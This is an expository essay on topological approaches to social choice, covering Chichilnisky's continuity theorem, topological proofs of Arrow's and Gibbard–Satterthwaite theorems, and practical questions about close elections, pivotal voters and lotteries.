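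Chèze's twin condition concerns a voter who adopts another voter's preference. If Carla switches to Ben's arrow, the city's arrow must move strictly closer to Ben's, or stay put if it already matched his. Chèze proved that for three or more voters, no continuous rule on a circle or sphere satisfies this condition.

The proof takes two voters at a time. Suppose Ben and Carla share the arrow x and the city's arrow is exactly opposite. Before Carla joined Ben, the city's arrow cannot have been any farther from x, because opposite is as far as an arrow can get. So her switch did not bring the city's arrow strictly closer, which violates the condition. It follows that the city's arrow is never opposite to one that the two share, and when they turn together it goes round once with them. Their degrees therefore add up to 1. The same is true of every pair of voters, so with three voters

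d₁ + d₂ = d₁ + d₃ = d₂ + d₃ = 1,

and each degree would have to be one half.

The twin condition is hard to defend as a requirement of fairness, because ordinary addition violates it. If Ben wants 0°, Carla 90° and Dan 270°, Carla's and Dan's arrows cancel, and the normalised sum is 0°, Ben's choice. If Carla switches to 0°, nothing offsets Dan's arrow, and the result moves to 333.4°, which is 26.6° away from Ben's choice even though Carla now agrees with him. Averaging on an arc also violates the condition. With Ben at 45°, Carla at 0° and Dan at 90°, the average is 45°, but it rises to 60° if Carla joins Ben.

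Chèze's participation condition is more convincing. It requires that adding a voter bring the city's arrow strictly closer to hers, unless it was already there. A rule that violates this condition has a no-show paradox, in which a voter may have no reason to turn out. The normalised sum almost satisfies the condition, because adding an arrow turns the total towards it unless the two are exactly opposite. Chèze proved that no family of continuous rules, with one rule for each number of voters, satisfies the condition everywhere on a circle or sphere. The proof again gives degrees of one half.

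He notes that the proofs fail if we remove a single point from the sphere. The average of angles satisfies the participation condition on the arc from 0° to 90°, because adding a voter always moves the average towards her angle.

### Arrow's theorem as a winding argument

All these results assume a continuous rule. Baryshnikov's *Unifying impossibility theorems* (1993) instead starts from Arrow's conditions and finds a circle in the finite model. Lauwers explains the proof for three candidates, A, B and C, whom voters rank without ties.

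The construction begins with six comparisons: A above B, B above A, A above C, C above A, B above C and C above B. Each holds in three of the six rankings. We draw a point for each comparison and connect two points with a line if both comparisons hold in some ranking. If three comparisons all hold in the same ranking, we also fill in the triangle between their points.

A line joins every two comparisons unless they contradict each other, as A above B and B above A do. The points and lines therefore form the corners and edges of an octahedron, which has eight triangular faces. Six faces are filled, one for each ranking. The other two are empty because their corners form cycles, with A above B, B above C and C above A, or the reverse. No ranking contains such a cycle, but majority voting can produce one.

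The two empty faces lie opposite each other, so the solid faces form a closed band. Going round it, we pass ABC, ACB, CAB, CBA, BCA, BAC and then ABC again. Each ranking differs from the next by one swap of neighbouring candidates. We can narrow the band to a circle without tearing it, so we can treat the set of rankings as a circle when counting turns.

Profiles have a similar complex, which is a figure made of points, lines and triangles. Each point represents how every voter ranks one pair of candidates, for example that Ben puts A above B and Carla puts B above A. There are 3 × 2ⁿ points for n voters, so two voters give 12. Lines and triangles connect points that can occur in the same profile.

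Under Arrow's independence condition, society's ranking of a pair depends only on how the voters rank that pair, so the rule sends each point of the profile complex to one corner of the octahedron. When three points occur together in some profile, society's ranking at that profile contains the three corresponding comparisons, so the rule sends solid triangles to solid triangles. We can then extend the rule continuously over the lines and triangles. Independence therefore lets us build a continuous map from a rule for a finite election without assuming continuity.

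To find Carla's degree, we follow a closed path through three points of the profile complex:

1. Everyone puts A above B.
2. Everyone puts C above A.
3. Carla puts B above C, and everyone else puts C above B.

Carla's comparisons form a cycle, while the others' all fit the ranking CAB. By the Pareto condition, society puts A above B at the first point and C above A at the second. If society agrees with the majority at the third point, its path goes round the solid face for CAB. That path can shrink to a point, so Carla's degree is 0. If society agrees with Carla instead, its path goes round an empty face and her degree is 1.

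The degree-sum formula holds here too, and the Pareto condition makes the degrees sum to 1. So exactly one voter prevails alone against everyone else, as on the circle of preference directions. That voter, say Carla, prevails on every pair, because paths that use other pairs give her the same degree.

In this model Carla is a real dictator. Suppose she prefers A to B, whatever the others think. Independence lets us move C without affecting the result for A and B. We put C between A and B in her ranking and above both in everyone else's. Society puts A above C, because Carla prevails even when everyone else disagrees with her, and C above B, because everyone agrees. It therefore puts A above B.

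The argument does not apply to majority voting, which sometimes returns a cycle, one of the two empty faces of the octahedron. If we allow cycles and fill in both faces, the band becomes a sphere, on which every closed path can shrink to a point, so there are no turns to count. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) assigns a surface to each rule that may return cycles. Arrow's theorem for three candidates then becomes the statement that if a rule meets independence and unanimity and has no dictator, its surface is non-orientable, meaning that it has no consistent pair of sides, like a Möbius strip.

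Someone who doubts continuity may not find the finite version more persuasive, because independence is just as controversial. It rules out the Borda count, which with three candidates gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and none for third. Lauwers writes that many theorists blame independence for the impossibility in Arrow's theorem. He cites Campbell and Kelly (1993), who argued that even if we drop the Pareto condition and allow dictators, any rule meeting Arrow's remaining conditions gives someone too much power or ranks too many pairs without regard to anyone's preferences. Saari relaxes independence by letting the position of a third candidate, C, count as evidence of how strongly a voter prefers A to B. Under his version, the Borda count is the only acceptable rule among those that award points by position.

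### Whether the hole is the cause

Lauwers cites an observation by Baryshnikov. Suppose the candidates stand in the order A, B, C from left to right, and no voter ranks B last. The excluded rankings, ACB and CAB, are neighbours on the band, so the remaining faces, ABC, BAC, BCA and CBA, form a strip with two free ends that can shrink to a point. These are Black's single-peaked rankings. With an odd number of voters, majority voting satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except the requirement that every ranking be allowed, and it returns the ranking of the median voter along the strip.

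This fits the idea that the hole causes the impossibility, but a smaller restriction does not. Suppose we exclude only ACB. The faces for ABC and CAB still touch at the corner for A above B, so the band still closes and the hole remains. Yet Ben and Carla can use a rule that satisfies independence and the Pareto condition and has no dictator. The rule puts B above A if either voter does, and follows Carla on the other two pairs.

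The rule always returns a ranking. The result differs from Carla's ranking only when she has ABC or CAB and Ben prefers B to A. A and B are adjacent in both rankings, so swapping them gives BAC or CBA. The swap would create a cycle only if Carla could have ACB. Her degree under this rule is still 1. The hole forces one voter to be dominant in Saari's sense, but it does not make her a dictator.

Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol (2022), in *A Combinatorial Topology Approach to Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, reached the same conclusion from a general study of such restrictions. They found that contractibility does not explain Arrow's theorem, contrary to a conjecture in the topological literature. Their proof for two voters and three candidates also counts turns, using the index lemma, which gives the number of times a closed curve in the plane goes round a point. The proof requires no algebraic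 topology, and they derive all larger cases from this one. The paper was published in *Social Choice and Welfare* in March 2026.

For two voters and three candidates, they identified exactly which restrictions allow a rule without a dictator. Lara, Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol (2024) report in *A Generalization of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem Through Combinatorial Topology* that nobody has a complete answer for larger elections. They prove that dictatorship remains unavoidable if the possible profiles include some in which society is strongly, but not completely, polarised over how to rank three alternatives, as well as certain other profiles.

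Another generalisation still allows every preference but replaces the comparisons between pairs of candidates. We can represent a ranking by a list of scores, one for each candidate. The lists that give A and B equal scores form a plane, and the planes for all pairs divide the space of scores into regions, one for each strict ranking. Hiroaki Terao replaced these planes with other collections of planes through the origin. Each voter chooses a region, and independence means that society's side of each plane depends only on the voters' sides of that plane. Terao proved that independence and unanimity still force a dictatorship if there are at least three planes and the collection does not split into independent parts. *A topological proof of Terao's generalized Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Okura 2024) proves this by extending Baryshnikov's construction.

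The requirement about independent parts is essential. Three separate yes-or-no questions, for example, correspond to three planes at right angles. All eight combinations of answers are possible, so all eight faces of the octahedron are solid and the set of preferences has the shape of a sphere. A sphere is not contractible, but majority voting on each question is anonymous, unanimous and independent when the number of voters is odd. So a hole in the set of preferences is not enough for an impossibility in the finite model. The comparisons must also constrain one another, as when A above B and B above C together force A above C.

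### Strategic voting

The same method works for rules that choose a single winner instead of a ranking. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, such a rule has a dictator if it can elect any of three or more candidates and no voter can ever gain by misreporting her ranking.

*A Topological Proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Baryshnikov and Root, 2023) keeps the profile complex but changes the complex of results. With three candidates, its points are "A loses", "B loses" and "C loses". Any two can be true together, but all three cannot, because someone has to win. The complex is therefore an empty triangle, which again has the shape of a circle.

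The proof uses monotonicity instead of independence. Monotonicity means that if A wins, and voters then change their rankings without moving A below anyone they had ranked it above, A must still win. A rule that never rewards misreporting and can elect any candidate is monotonic, and it also elects any candidate whom everyone ranks first.

Suppose Ben prefers A to B and Carla prefers B to A. If both rank A and B in the top two places, C cannot win. Otherwise, we could move A to first place in both rankings without moving C below any candidate it was above, and C would still win although both voters rank A first. So the winner is A or B. If it is A, then B cannot win at any profile where Ben and Carla have these preferences between A and B. If B did, we could move A and B to the top of both rankings, keeping their order, and by monotonicity B would still win, which contradicts A winning at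 that profile.

The voters' ranking of A and B therefore determines which of the two must lose. This gives a continuous map from the profile complex to the triangle. Baryshnikov and Root show that exactly one voter has degree 1, and that she is a dictator.

Monotonicity, like continuity and independence, is a condition on how results at different profiles relate. But it has a better defence, because it follows from the requirement that no voter should ever do worse by being honest. Little's objection that we have no reason to link results before and after tastes change does not apply here, because a voter who considers lying compares two reports she could make today, with the same tastes.

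### Small changes between finite options

Other authors have tried to carry continuity itself over to rankings. In a 1987 paper, Baigent required a rule to preserve proximity. Suppose we have a measure of distance between rankings, and let the distance between two profiles be the sum of the distances between each voter's two rankings. If profile Q is closer to P than profile R is, then the result at Q must be closer to the result at P than the result at R is. Lauwers reports that no anonymous and unanimous rule meets this condition, whatever the measures of distance.

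The proof for two voters is short, and it requires only that the result at Q be no farther away. Let p and q be two different rankings, and suppose Ben starts at p and Carla at q. If they swap, two rankings change, but if Carla moves to p, only one does, so (p, p) is closer to the start than (q, p) is. By anonymity, the swap leaves the result unchanged. The result at (p, p) must therefore also be the same as the result at the start, so the result at the start is p. The same argument with (q, q) shows that it is q, which is a contradiction.

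This impossibility needs only two different preferences and does not depend on holes, so it also applies to single-peaked rankings and to the arc from 0° to 90°. With Ben at 0° and Carla at 90°, swapping their preferences is a large change that leaves the average at 45°, while moving Carla to 0° is a smaller change that moves the average to 0°. Baigent's condition rules this out even though continuity allows it. The condition is therefore much stronger than continuity, and little about Chichilnisky's theorem follows from the impossibility. According to Lauwers, later papers by Baigent and Nitzan relaxed the condition and found rules that work.

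Baryshnikov proposed a closer analogue in 1997. A group of n people must choose one of k picnic sites around a lake, and each names a favourite. The rule must be anonymous and unanimous. It must also be stable, meaning that if one person switches to a neighbouring site, the group's choice moves by at most one site. He showed that no such rule exists when k is greater than 2n.

We can prove this by counting how many times the chosen site goes round the lake. Let everyone start at the same site and go round together, with one person moving one site at a time. By unanimity, the chosen site also goes round once. Now change the order of the moves, one pair at a time, until each person goes all the way round before the next begins. Each change replaces two sides of a small square of profiles with the other two. The chosen site moves at most four places around the square, which is not enough to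 go round a lake with more than four sites, so the total number of turns stays at one. But by anonymity each person contributes the same whole number of turns, so with n people the total must be a multiple of n, which is impossible if n is at least two.

For two people the limit is exact. With four sites, to the north, east, south and west, the following rule is anonymous, unanimous and stable. If the two people agree, they go to the site they both name. If they name north and west, they go north. If they name south and west, they go south. In every other case they go east. With five sites no rule has all three properties, because the sites are close enough together to behave like a circle.

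The theorem does not cover a lake with ten sites and a million people. With so few sites, a stable rule can still let one person in a million move the choice a tenth of the way round the lake, so stability hardly limits the effect of a small change in opinion. The analogy with Chichilnisky's theorem is good when there are many options and few voters, but most elections have few options and many voters.

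### Ties in place of small changes

Fang proposed another substitute for continuity in September 2026. Voters may rank candidates as tied, and the smallest change of opinion is to turn a strict preference into a tie. A rule is face-monotonic if, when voters replace strict preferences with ties, the social ranking either stays the same or changes only by replacing strict preferences with ties.

Fang proves that if a set of rankings has an anonymous, unanimous and face-monotonic rule for some number of voters greater than one, then each connected piece of the set is contractible. To give the set a shape, he draws a point for each ranking and connects two rankings if one results from the other by adding ties. With three candidates, this gives the circle of rankings described in the background section. A face-monotonic rule preserves these connections, so it extends to a continuous map. Fang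 then applies Weinberger's theorem, so his conclusion about finite elections depends on a theorem about continuous rules.

The theorem excludes total indifference, as Chichilnisky's original model does. Adding enough ties to any ranking produces total indifference, so it would be connected to every point, and any set that contained it would be contractible. Including it would also allow a rule under which society adopts the most detailed ranking that can be obtained from every voter's ranking by adding ties. This rule is anonymous, unanimous and face-monotonic, but it leaves society completely indifferent if two voters have opposite rankings. The dispute about indifference in the continuous model therefore arises in the finite model too.

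Fang defends face-monotonicity with an example of strategic voting. Three committee members rank proposals a, b and c, and the committee combines their rankings by the Borda count. Proposals tied in a member's ranking share their points, and the committee breaks ties in total points in the order a, b, c. The second member's ranking is b, c, a and the third's is c, a, b.

| First member's report | Points for a | Points for b | Points for c | Committee's ranking |
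|---|---|---|---|---|
| a above b above c | 3 | 3 | 3 | a, b, c |
| a and b tied, both above c | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 | b, c, a |

The first member has only replaced a strict preference with a tie, but the committee has reversed two comparisons. If the top two proposals go to a final vote, a member who considers a and b equal does better by pretending to prefer a, because c then drops out. Face-monotonicity rules out this incentive to exaggerate.

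Face monotonicity also has a serious drawback, which is that every two-voter rule satisfying it sometimes ignores the only person with a preference between two options. Suppose everyone ranks c last, Ben prefers a to b, and Carla prefers b to a. If society puts a above b, suppose Ben becomes indifferent between them. Only Carla now has a preference between a and b, but society may not adopt it, because that would reverse society's strict preference. If society instead ties a and b or puts b above a, suppose Carla becomes indifferent. Now only Ben has a preference, and again society may not adopt it.

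When everyone ranks the same candidate last, the set of rankings is contractible even without total indifference, and Fang uses the same rule, in which society adopts the most detailed common ranking. Under this rule, if 999,999 voters prefer a to b and one considers them equal, so does society. His rule for single-peaked rankings of three candidates is more responsive. There are nine such rankings if we allow ties, and they lie in a row, so society can take the median. If the number of voters is even, Fang adds an artificial vote for the middle ranking, which puts the middle candidate first and ties the other two. With more than three candidates, the single-peaked rankings are still contractible, but nobody knows whether a suitable rule always exists.

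## The view that elections need not be continuous

Baigent, Baryshnikov and Fang each looked for a condition that could replace continuity in a finite election. A simpler response to Chichilnisky's theorem is to keep anonymity and unanimity and accept that a voting rule will sometimes jump, since every election with more than one possible winner jumps somewhere.

### Winners and preferences

Suppose the city elects a mayor. Candidate A promises $80 million for schools and $20 million for roads, and candidate B promises the reverse. A resident with a linear preference favours A if her arrow is at 44° and B if it is at 46°. If Ben is a dictator, the city's arrow matches his and turns smoothly with it. But when his arrow passes 45°, his choice of mayor jumps from A to B.

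The only continuous rules for choosing a winner are those that elect the same candidate at every profile. Candidates are separate people, so we can set the distance between any two of them to 1. A rule is then continuous only if, at every profile, small enough changes leave the winner the same. Suppose a continuous rule elects A at one profile but not at another, and we gradually turn the voters' arrows from the first to the second. A's initial run of wins must end at some moment. A wins just before that moment, so by continuity A also wins at that moment and for a short time afterwards, which is a contradiction.

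This argument requires only that the set of profiles be connected, so that voters can move gradually from any profile to any other. It does not use anonymity or unanimity. Restricting preferences to a contractible space, as Chichilnisky and Heal proposed, does not help, because contractible spaces are connected. On the arc from 0° to 90°, the median angle gives a continuous social preference, but the mayor still changes when the median passes 45°.

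Chichilnisky's theorem is about rules whose results are social preferences, which form a circle or a sphere. These spaces are connected, so a continuous rule can give different results at different profiles, as dictatorship and the weighted sum do. Such a rule is impossible only if it must also be anonymous and unanimous. The jump in a mayoral election is therefore not an example of the theorem, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one way of electing mayors to another. Baigent and Huang remarked that Chichilnisky's approach cannot extend the impossibility to rules that choose options instead of ranking them, although Baigent's version, based on distances between rankings, can.

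The city could use a continuous rule to find a social preference and then choose the option ranked highest by that preference, but this second step is discontinuous, like Ben's choice of mayor. The same can happen with budgets. If the city's arrow is at 89°, the best policy in the square gives $100 million to each service. If it is at 91°, the best policy gives roads $100 million and schools nothing. A continuous social preference is more useful to a city that changes its budget in small steps, because similar arrows then lead to similar budgets.

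### Finite ballots

With three candidates and no ties, a voter can submit only six rankings, so a fixed number of voters can produce only finitely many profiles. Any distance on a finite set has a smallest positive value, so the topology it induces is discrete and every voting rule is continuous.

Lauwers considers this topology natural for a contest between a few candidates and calls continuity "an empty device" in that setting. He finds continuity reasonable for budgets but says it has a drawback there too. He cites Campbell's 1992 result that if individual and social preferences are all continuous, Arrow's independence condition leads to unattractive rules, such as dictatorship or a rule that always reverses one person's preference.

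Any voting rule is continuous if there are only finitely many possible ballots, but a small change in one ballot can still greatly change the result. Suppose residents report their arrows to the nearest degree, and the city uses the normalised sum with a fixed way of breaking ties. This rule is continuous because there are only 360 possible ballots. Yet if Ben votes for 0°, the result almost reverses when Carla's ballot changes from 179° to 181°. A useful stability condition for finite ballots has to limit how much the result can change when a ballot changes slightly, as Baryshnikov's condition for picnic sites did.

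Opinions may also vary continuously even though ballots do not. A resident whose arrow turns gradually from 44° to 46° must switch her vote from A to B at some point. This jump occurs before anyone counts the votes, so no method of counting can remove it.

Baigent and Huang distinguished two claims. The first is that small changes in individual preferences should not cause large changes in the social preference. The second is that topology is the best framework for studying such changes. They did not challenge the first, but they rejected the second because they saw no way to single out one topology as the right one. They preferred to measure the distance between two rankings by counting the pairs that the rankings order differently. By this measure, ABC is closer to ACB, which reverses one pair, than to CBA, which reverses three. Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) used this measure in some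 of the earliest work on social choice, and Kemeny and Snell derived it from axioms in 1962.

They also objected to how Chichilnisky compares profiles. She does so voter by voter, so if Ben at 0° and Carla at 90° swap preferences, the new profile is far from the old one, although an anonymous rule must treat the two alike. In papers from 1984 and 1985, Baigent had measured closeness without regard to who holds which preference and found that the impossibility remained. We should expect this, because for anonymous rules the two versions of continuity are equivalent.

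The doubts about topology are therefore more serious than the complaint about voters' identities. Continuity is a premise of all the main results in Baigent's 2010 survey, so he included a critical discussion of its justification. If the first of the two claims is right but continuity expresses it badly, we need to know how often a rule's outcome jumps and how far.

### How often one voter can turn the result

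Computer designers have faced a similar question. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport 2012) discusses the old puzzle of an ass that starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. The ass's position after any given time depends continuously on where it started. If it starts at either bale, it stays there, so some starting points between them must leave it short of both. Lamport concluded that no continuous mechanism can always make a discrete decision about a continuous input within a fixed time. For example, a circuit that must settle on 0 or 1 may get stuck at a voltage in between. Designers cannot eliminate this failure, but they can make it much rarer than other faults by giving the circuit enough time to settle.

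We can calculate how rare the trouble is for the normalised sum. Suppose there are two issues and n voters, and each voter's arrow points in an independent, uniformly random direction. Let s be the sum of all arrows except Carla's. As her arrow turns, the tip of the total moves round a circle of radius one centred on the tip of s.

- If s is shorter than 1, this circle goes round the origin, so Carla can give the result any direction she likes.
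- If s is longer than 1, the origin is outside the circle. She can turn the result away from the direction of s by at most the angle whose sine is 1 divided by the length of s.

With two voters, s is Ben's arrow, which has length exactly 1, so Carla can obtain only directions less than 90° from his. With three, s is the sum of Ben's and Dan's arrows, and it is shorter than 1 if they are more than 120° apart, which has probability 1/3. For any n of three or more, the probability that s is shorter than 1 is 1/n. This follows from Rayleigh's theorem about random walks: a walker who takes n − 1 steps of length 1 in random directions ends less than 1 from the starting point with probability 1/n.

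Bernardi (2010), in *Short Proof of Rayleigh's Theorem and Extensions*, gives an elementary proof. The voters are divided into three groups, whose sums have lengths a, b and c. For fixed lengths, the directions of the sums are still random. If the lengths can form a triangle, the second and third sums combined have length less than a with probability α/180°, where α is the angle opposite the side a. The corresponding probabilities for b and c depend in the same way on their opposite angles. The three probabilities add up to 1 because the angles of a triangle add up to 180°. If the lengths cannot form a triangle, one of them exceeds the other two combined, so its probability is 1 and the others are 0.

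Now let p(k) be the probability that the sum of k voters' arrows is longer than the sum of everyone else's. If the groups have i, j and k members, then

p(i) + p(j) + p(k) = 1.

Merging the first two groups gives p(i + j) + p(k) = 1, because one of the two remaining sums must be longer. Therefore p(i + j) = p(i) + p(j), and so p(k) = k·p(1). Since p(1) + p(n − 1) = 1, we get n·p(1) = 1. The probability that Carla's arrow is longer than the sum of everyone else's arrows is therefore 1/n.

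With 10,000 voters, she can obtain any direction she likes in one in 10,000 elections. The table also shows her chances of turning the result by smaller amounts. The first two rows use a normal approximation.

| How far Carla can turn the result | Length of everyone else's sum | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1° | Below 57.3 | 28% |
| More than 10° | Below 5.76 | 0.33% |
| To any direction | Below 1 | 0.01% |

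Each of the n voters has a 1/n probability of being able to choose the result alone, so on average one voter per election can. These voters are concentrated in a few close elections, because a voter can have this power only if the sum of all the arrows, including her own, is shorter than 2. With 10,000 voters, the sum is that short in about 4 elections in 10,000. In those elections, about a quarter of the voters on average could each have chosen the result alone, and in all the others nobody could.

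The more issues there are, the less likely it is that Carla can obtain whatever direction she chooses, because the other voters' arrows must nearly cancel along every axis at once. In a vote between two options, if everyone decides by tossing a fair coin, the chance that 10,000 other voters split evenly is about 0.8%, and it falls in proportion to 1/√n as the number of voters, n, grows. With three issues and 10,000 voters, the chance that she can do this is about 1 in 700,000.

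Real opinions are not spread evenly around the circle. Suppose each voter has a 10% chance of pointing to 0° and is otherwise equally likely to point in any direction. With 10,000 voters, the sum of everyone else's vectors is then about 1,000 long, and Carla can turn the result by only about 0.06°. The chance that the sum is shorter than 1 is less than 1 in 10⁴⁰. But two opposed blocs of nearly equal size would make a near-cancellation much more likely.

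Xia's *The Smoothed Satisfaction of Voting Axioms* studies elections between a fixed number of candidates without assuming uniform opinion, which he notes many researchers have criticised as unrealistic. In his model, an adversary chooses each voter's tendencies to make an axiom fail as often as possible, and independent random variation then determines the votes. The participation axiom says that no voter gains by staying at home. Under mild conditions and for a wide range of rules, the adversary can make it fail with a probability at most of order 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. Xia also tested nine rules on 315 sets of real election ballots, and none violated the axiom more than 0.6% of the time.

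Xia also studied the Condorcet criterion, which requires a rule to elect any candidate who beats every other candidate head to head. Under some rules, the adversary can keep violations of this criterion likely no matter how many people vote. The veto rule, which elects the candidate whom the fewest voters rank last, violated it in about a quarter of the real elections. So showing that a rule sometimes violates an axiom does not establish how much the violation matters.

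### Saari's warning about rare profiles

Saari warned that axioms can make a rule look best because of a few rare profiles. His example concerns positional rules, which award points for each place in a voter's ranking. With three candidates, plurality voting, which counts only first places, is the only positional rule that treats voters and candidates equally and always elects a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first.

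Saari then examined the profiles that set plurality apart. Suppose 50,000 voters rank Joyce first, Lillian second and Connie third, and another 50,000 rank Lillian first, Connie second and Joyce third. One more vote for Joyce gives her a majority of first places. But half the voters rank her last, and nobody ranks Lillian last. If a first place is worth one point and a second place half a point, Lillian wins by about 75,000 points to 50,001. Saari considers Lillian the natural choice, so in his view the profiles that seemed to favour plurality show a flaw in it. He concluded that we should compare rules over all profiles.

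We can apply his advice to continuity. The normalised sum is discontinuous only where the arrows cancel exactly, which has probability zero under uniform opinion. A continuous and unanimous rule has to treat voters unequally, and it may do so at ordinary profiles. For example, the weighted sum gives different results when Ben and Carla swap preferences, unless their arrows coincide or are exactly 60° apart. Compared over all profiles, the normalised sum looks fairer, but small errors can also have large effects on it when the arrows nearly cancel.

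### Why close elections matter

Defenders of continuity can reply that errors and disputes matter most in close elections. In Canada's April 2025 federal election, the Liberal candidate in Terrebonne, Quebec, won by one vote. *The Supreme Court of Canada Annulled a Federal Election Riding Result* (Lee, 2026) reports that an election official had put the wrong postal code on return envelopes for about 40 postal voters. One of them posted her ballot 22 days before the election, but it came back undelivered after polling day. The Supreme Court annulled the result in February 2026 and gave its reasons that September, in *Sinclair-Desgagné v. Canada (Chief Electoral Officer)* (2026), with three of nine judges dissenting. *Supreme Court explains why it invalidated Terrebonne results in 2025 federal election* (Lowrie, 2026) reports that the court acted to protect public trust in elections.

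Such results are rare in any one contest, but there are many contests. Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026) quotes a report that four incoming members of the New Hampshire House of Representatives won by one vote in November 2026. In the same month, congressional candidates in North Carolina and Minnesota sought recounts when they were about 300 votes behind. Greene's *How Do Election Recounts Work* (2026) notes that 26 states and Washington, D.C., recount automatically when the margin is small enough.

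The figure of 1/n also leaves out part of the risk, because errors can affect many ballots at once. Suppose the city's questionnaire misplaces every resident's arrow by an independent error of up to 2° either way. If opinion is uniform and the electorate is large, the normalised sum has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of pointing more than 90° from its correct direction. Adding voters does not reduce this chance, because the typical sizes of the sum and the combined error both grow in proportion to √n. If opinion leans in some direction, the sum grows in proportion to n, and the risk soon becomes negligible.

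The Terrebonne election shows why close elections need care, but not that voting rules should be continuous. Any rule that can elect either candidate has a point at which the winner changes. The practical remedies for a close result are accurate counting, recounts and, if necessary, a new election.

In a 2008 newspaper article, Charles Seife proposed settling very close elections by tossing a coin, to avoid lawsuits over exact counts. Lamport, who mentions the article in his note on the history of *Buridan's Principle*, replied that the scheme had an obvious flaw to anyone familiar with the principle, though he granted that counting votes is not exactly an instance of it. Officials would still have to decide which elections were very close. If the limit were 100 votes, a candidate ahead by 101 would win outright, while one ahead by 100 would have only an even chance, so candidates could sue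 over whether the lead was 100 or 101. Automatic recounts also have a cutoff, but less depends on it, because a recount changes the winner only if the first count was wrong.

### Drawing a voter at random

A lottery can also replace the usual rule entirely. Each resident submits an arrow, and the city adopts the arrow of one resident drawn at random. If we treat the result as a list of probabilities, this method meets all of Chichilnisky's conditions. It is anonymous because every resident has the same chance of being drawn. It is unanimous because the city is certain to adopt an arrow that all residents share. It is continuous because a small turn in Carla's arrow only slightly moves a direction that has probability 1/n.

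This does not contradict the theorem, because the results are now lotteries over arrows instead of single arrows. Mixing two lotteries always produces another lottery, so the space of lotteries is convex and has no hole. With Ben at 0° and Carla at 179°, each arrow has a probability of one half. If Carla's arrow turns to 181°, her half of the probability moves by 2° and Ben's stays at 0°.

Lotteries work less well for choosing a mayor. If the person drawn picks the mayor, A's chance of winning is the share of residents who prefer A, so it changes by only 1/n, or 0.0001 in a city of 10,000, when one resident's arrow passes 45°. But if all the residents' arrows turn together from 44° to 46°, A's chance falls from 1 to 0 at 45°. The same jump occurs under any method that always elects the candidate everyone prefers, so no such method of choosing between two candidates can be continuous, even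 if it uses a lottery.

The draw also rules out compromise. If Ben is at 0° and Carla is at 90°, each has an even chance of getting what they want, and the city never moves toward 45°. Suppose the city can move its budget by $1 million in the chosen direction. At 45°, schools and roads each gain about $710,000, but under the draw they gain only $500,000 each on average. If Ben and Carla care only about the average gain to their own service, both prefer the compromise.

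If the city can divide what it is choosing, it can use the probabilities as shares and leave nothing to chance. It could split a fund between projects in proportion to their votes, or let two people hold an office for different parts of a term. If the city must make a single choice, however, a candidate with 49% of the vote has a 49% chance of beating one with 51%. Repeating the draw with the same ballots could reverse the result, even if nobody had made an error in reporting or counting them.

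## How single-issue voters fit the assumptions

Chichilnisky's theorem applies when residents may want change in any direction. Some people vote on a single issue, however, and an electorate of such people may have only a few possible preferences. Whether the theorem still applies depends partly on how these people rank policies. Three residents who all call themselves school voters could have three different rankings:

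- Ben ignores roads. He prefers whichever policy gives schools more, and he is indifferent between policies that give schools the same amount.
- Eva also puts schools first, but if two policies give schools the same amount, she prefers the one that gives more to roads.
- Farid wants schools to have at least $60 million. To him, all policies that meet this threshold are equally good, and all policies that miss it are equally bad.

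### Ignoring every other issue

Ben's utility function is U = s, where s is the school budget in millions. Its gradient is (1, 0) at every policy, so he has a linear preference and his arrow is at 0°. He meets both requirements that Lauwers lists for individual preferences, since he is never satiated and his arrow is constant and therefore varies smoothly.

Ben's single-issue preference is an ordinary point on the circle. A resident at 1° values a dollar for roads as much as 1.7 cents for schools, and would vote the same way as Ben on almost any pair of budgets. With three issues, the sphere has six single-issue directions, one for more and one for less of each service, and every further issue adds two.

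A voter who wants schools to get a particular amount fits the assumptions less well. Suppose a resident thinks schools should get exactly $60 million and cares about nothing else. Her arrow is at 0° when the school budget is below $60 million and at 180° when it is above. Along the line where the budget equals $60 million, her gradient is zero. The original model excludes her for this reason, although Chichilnisky's 1982 version allows the social preference to have a zero gradient on a line.

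### Using other issues to break ties

Eva's ranking is lexicographic. It works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. *On Linear and Lexicographic Orders, Majority Rule and Equilibrium* (Nitzan, 1976) studies such rankings alongside linear ones. Lexicographic rankings do not fit Chichilnisky's model because no utility function, even a discontinuous one, represents them.

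To see why, suppose that some function U represents Eva's ranking, and write (s, r) for the policy that gives s million to schools and r million to roads. For every s, Eva prefers (s, 100) to (s, 0), so U gives the first policy a higher number, and there is an interval between the two numbers. She prefers any policy that gives schools more than s to both of these, so the interval for a larger school budget lies entirely above the interval for a smaller one. The intervals therefore never overlap, and each contains a fraction that the others do not. Every school budget between 0 and 100 would then have its own fraction. But there are more amounts between 0 and 100 than there are fractions, because all the fractions can be arranged in a single infinite list and the amounts cannot, so U cannot exist.

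In the 1950s the economist Gerard Debreu proved that any complete, transitive and continuous preference on a space such as the square has a continuous utility function. Eva's preference is complete and transitive but not continuous. She prefers (51, 0), (50.1, 0) and (50.01, 0) to (50, 100), as she would any policy with a school budget above 50. But she prefers (50, 100) to (50, 0), the limit of those policies as the school budget falls to 50. This kind of continuity concerns how one person's ranking changes across policies, whereas Chichilnisky's condition concerns how a rule's result changes across profiles.

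Linear preferences can come very close to Eva's. One example is the utility function s + εr, where ε is a small positive number. As ε shrinks to 0, the function approaches Ben's utility function, s, and its arrow turns toward 0°. But for every positive ε, it ranks (0, 1) strictly above (0, 0), as Eva does, while Ben is indifferent between these policies.

The limit depends on the topology. It is Ben's ranking if we compare arrows, and Eva's if we compare rankings one pair of policies at a time, because for any two policies, the function ranks them as she does once ε is small enough. The topology of closed convergence does not distinguish their two rankings, because whenever Ben considers two policies equally good, a tiny change in the school budget of one gives a pair that Eva ranks in whichever order we like.

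If the city sets budgets in whole millions of dollars, the function s + 0.005r ranks every pair of policies exactly as Eva does, because even $100 million for roads adds only 0.5, less than one more million for schools adds. She can submit an arrow at 0.29° and the city loses no information about her. If the city sets budgets to the dollar, the weight on roads, ε, must be below one hundred-millionth, and no questionnaire could distinguish her arrow from Ben's.

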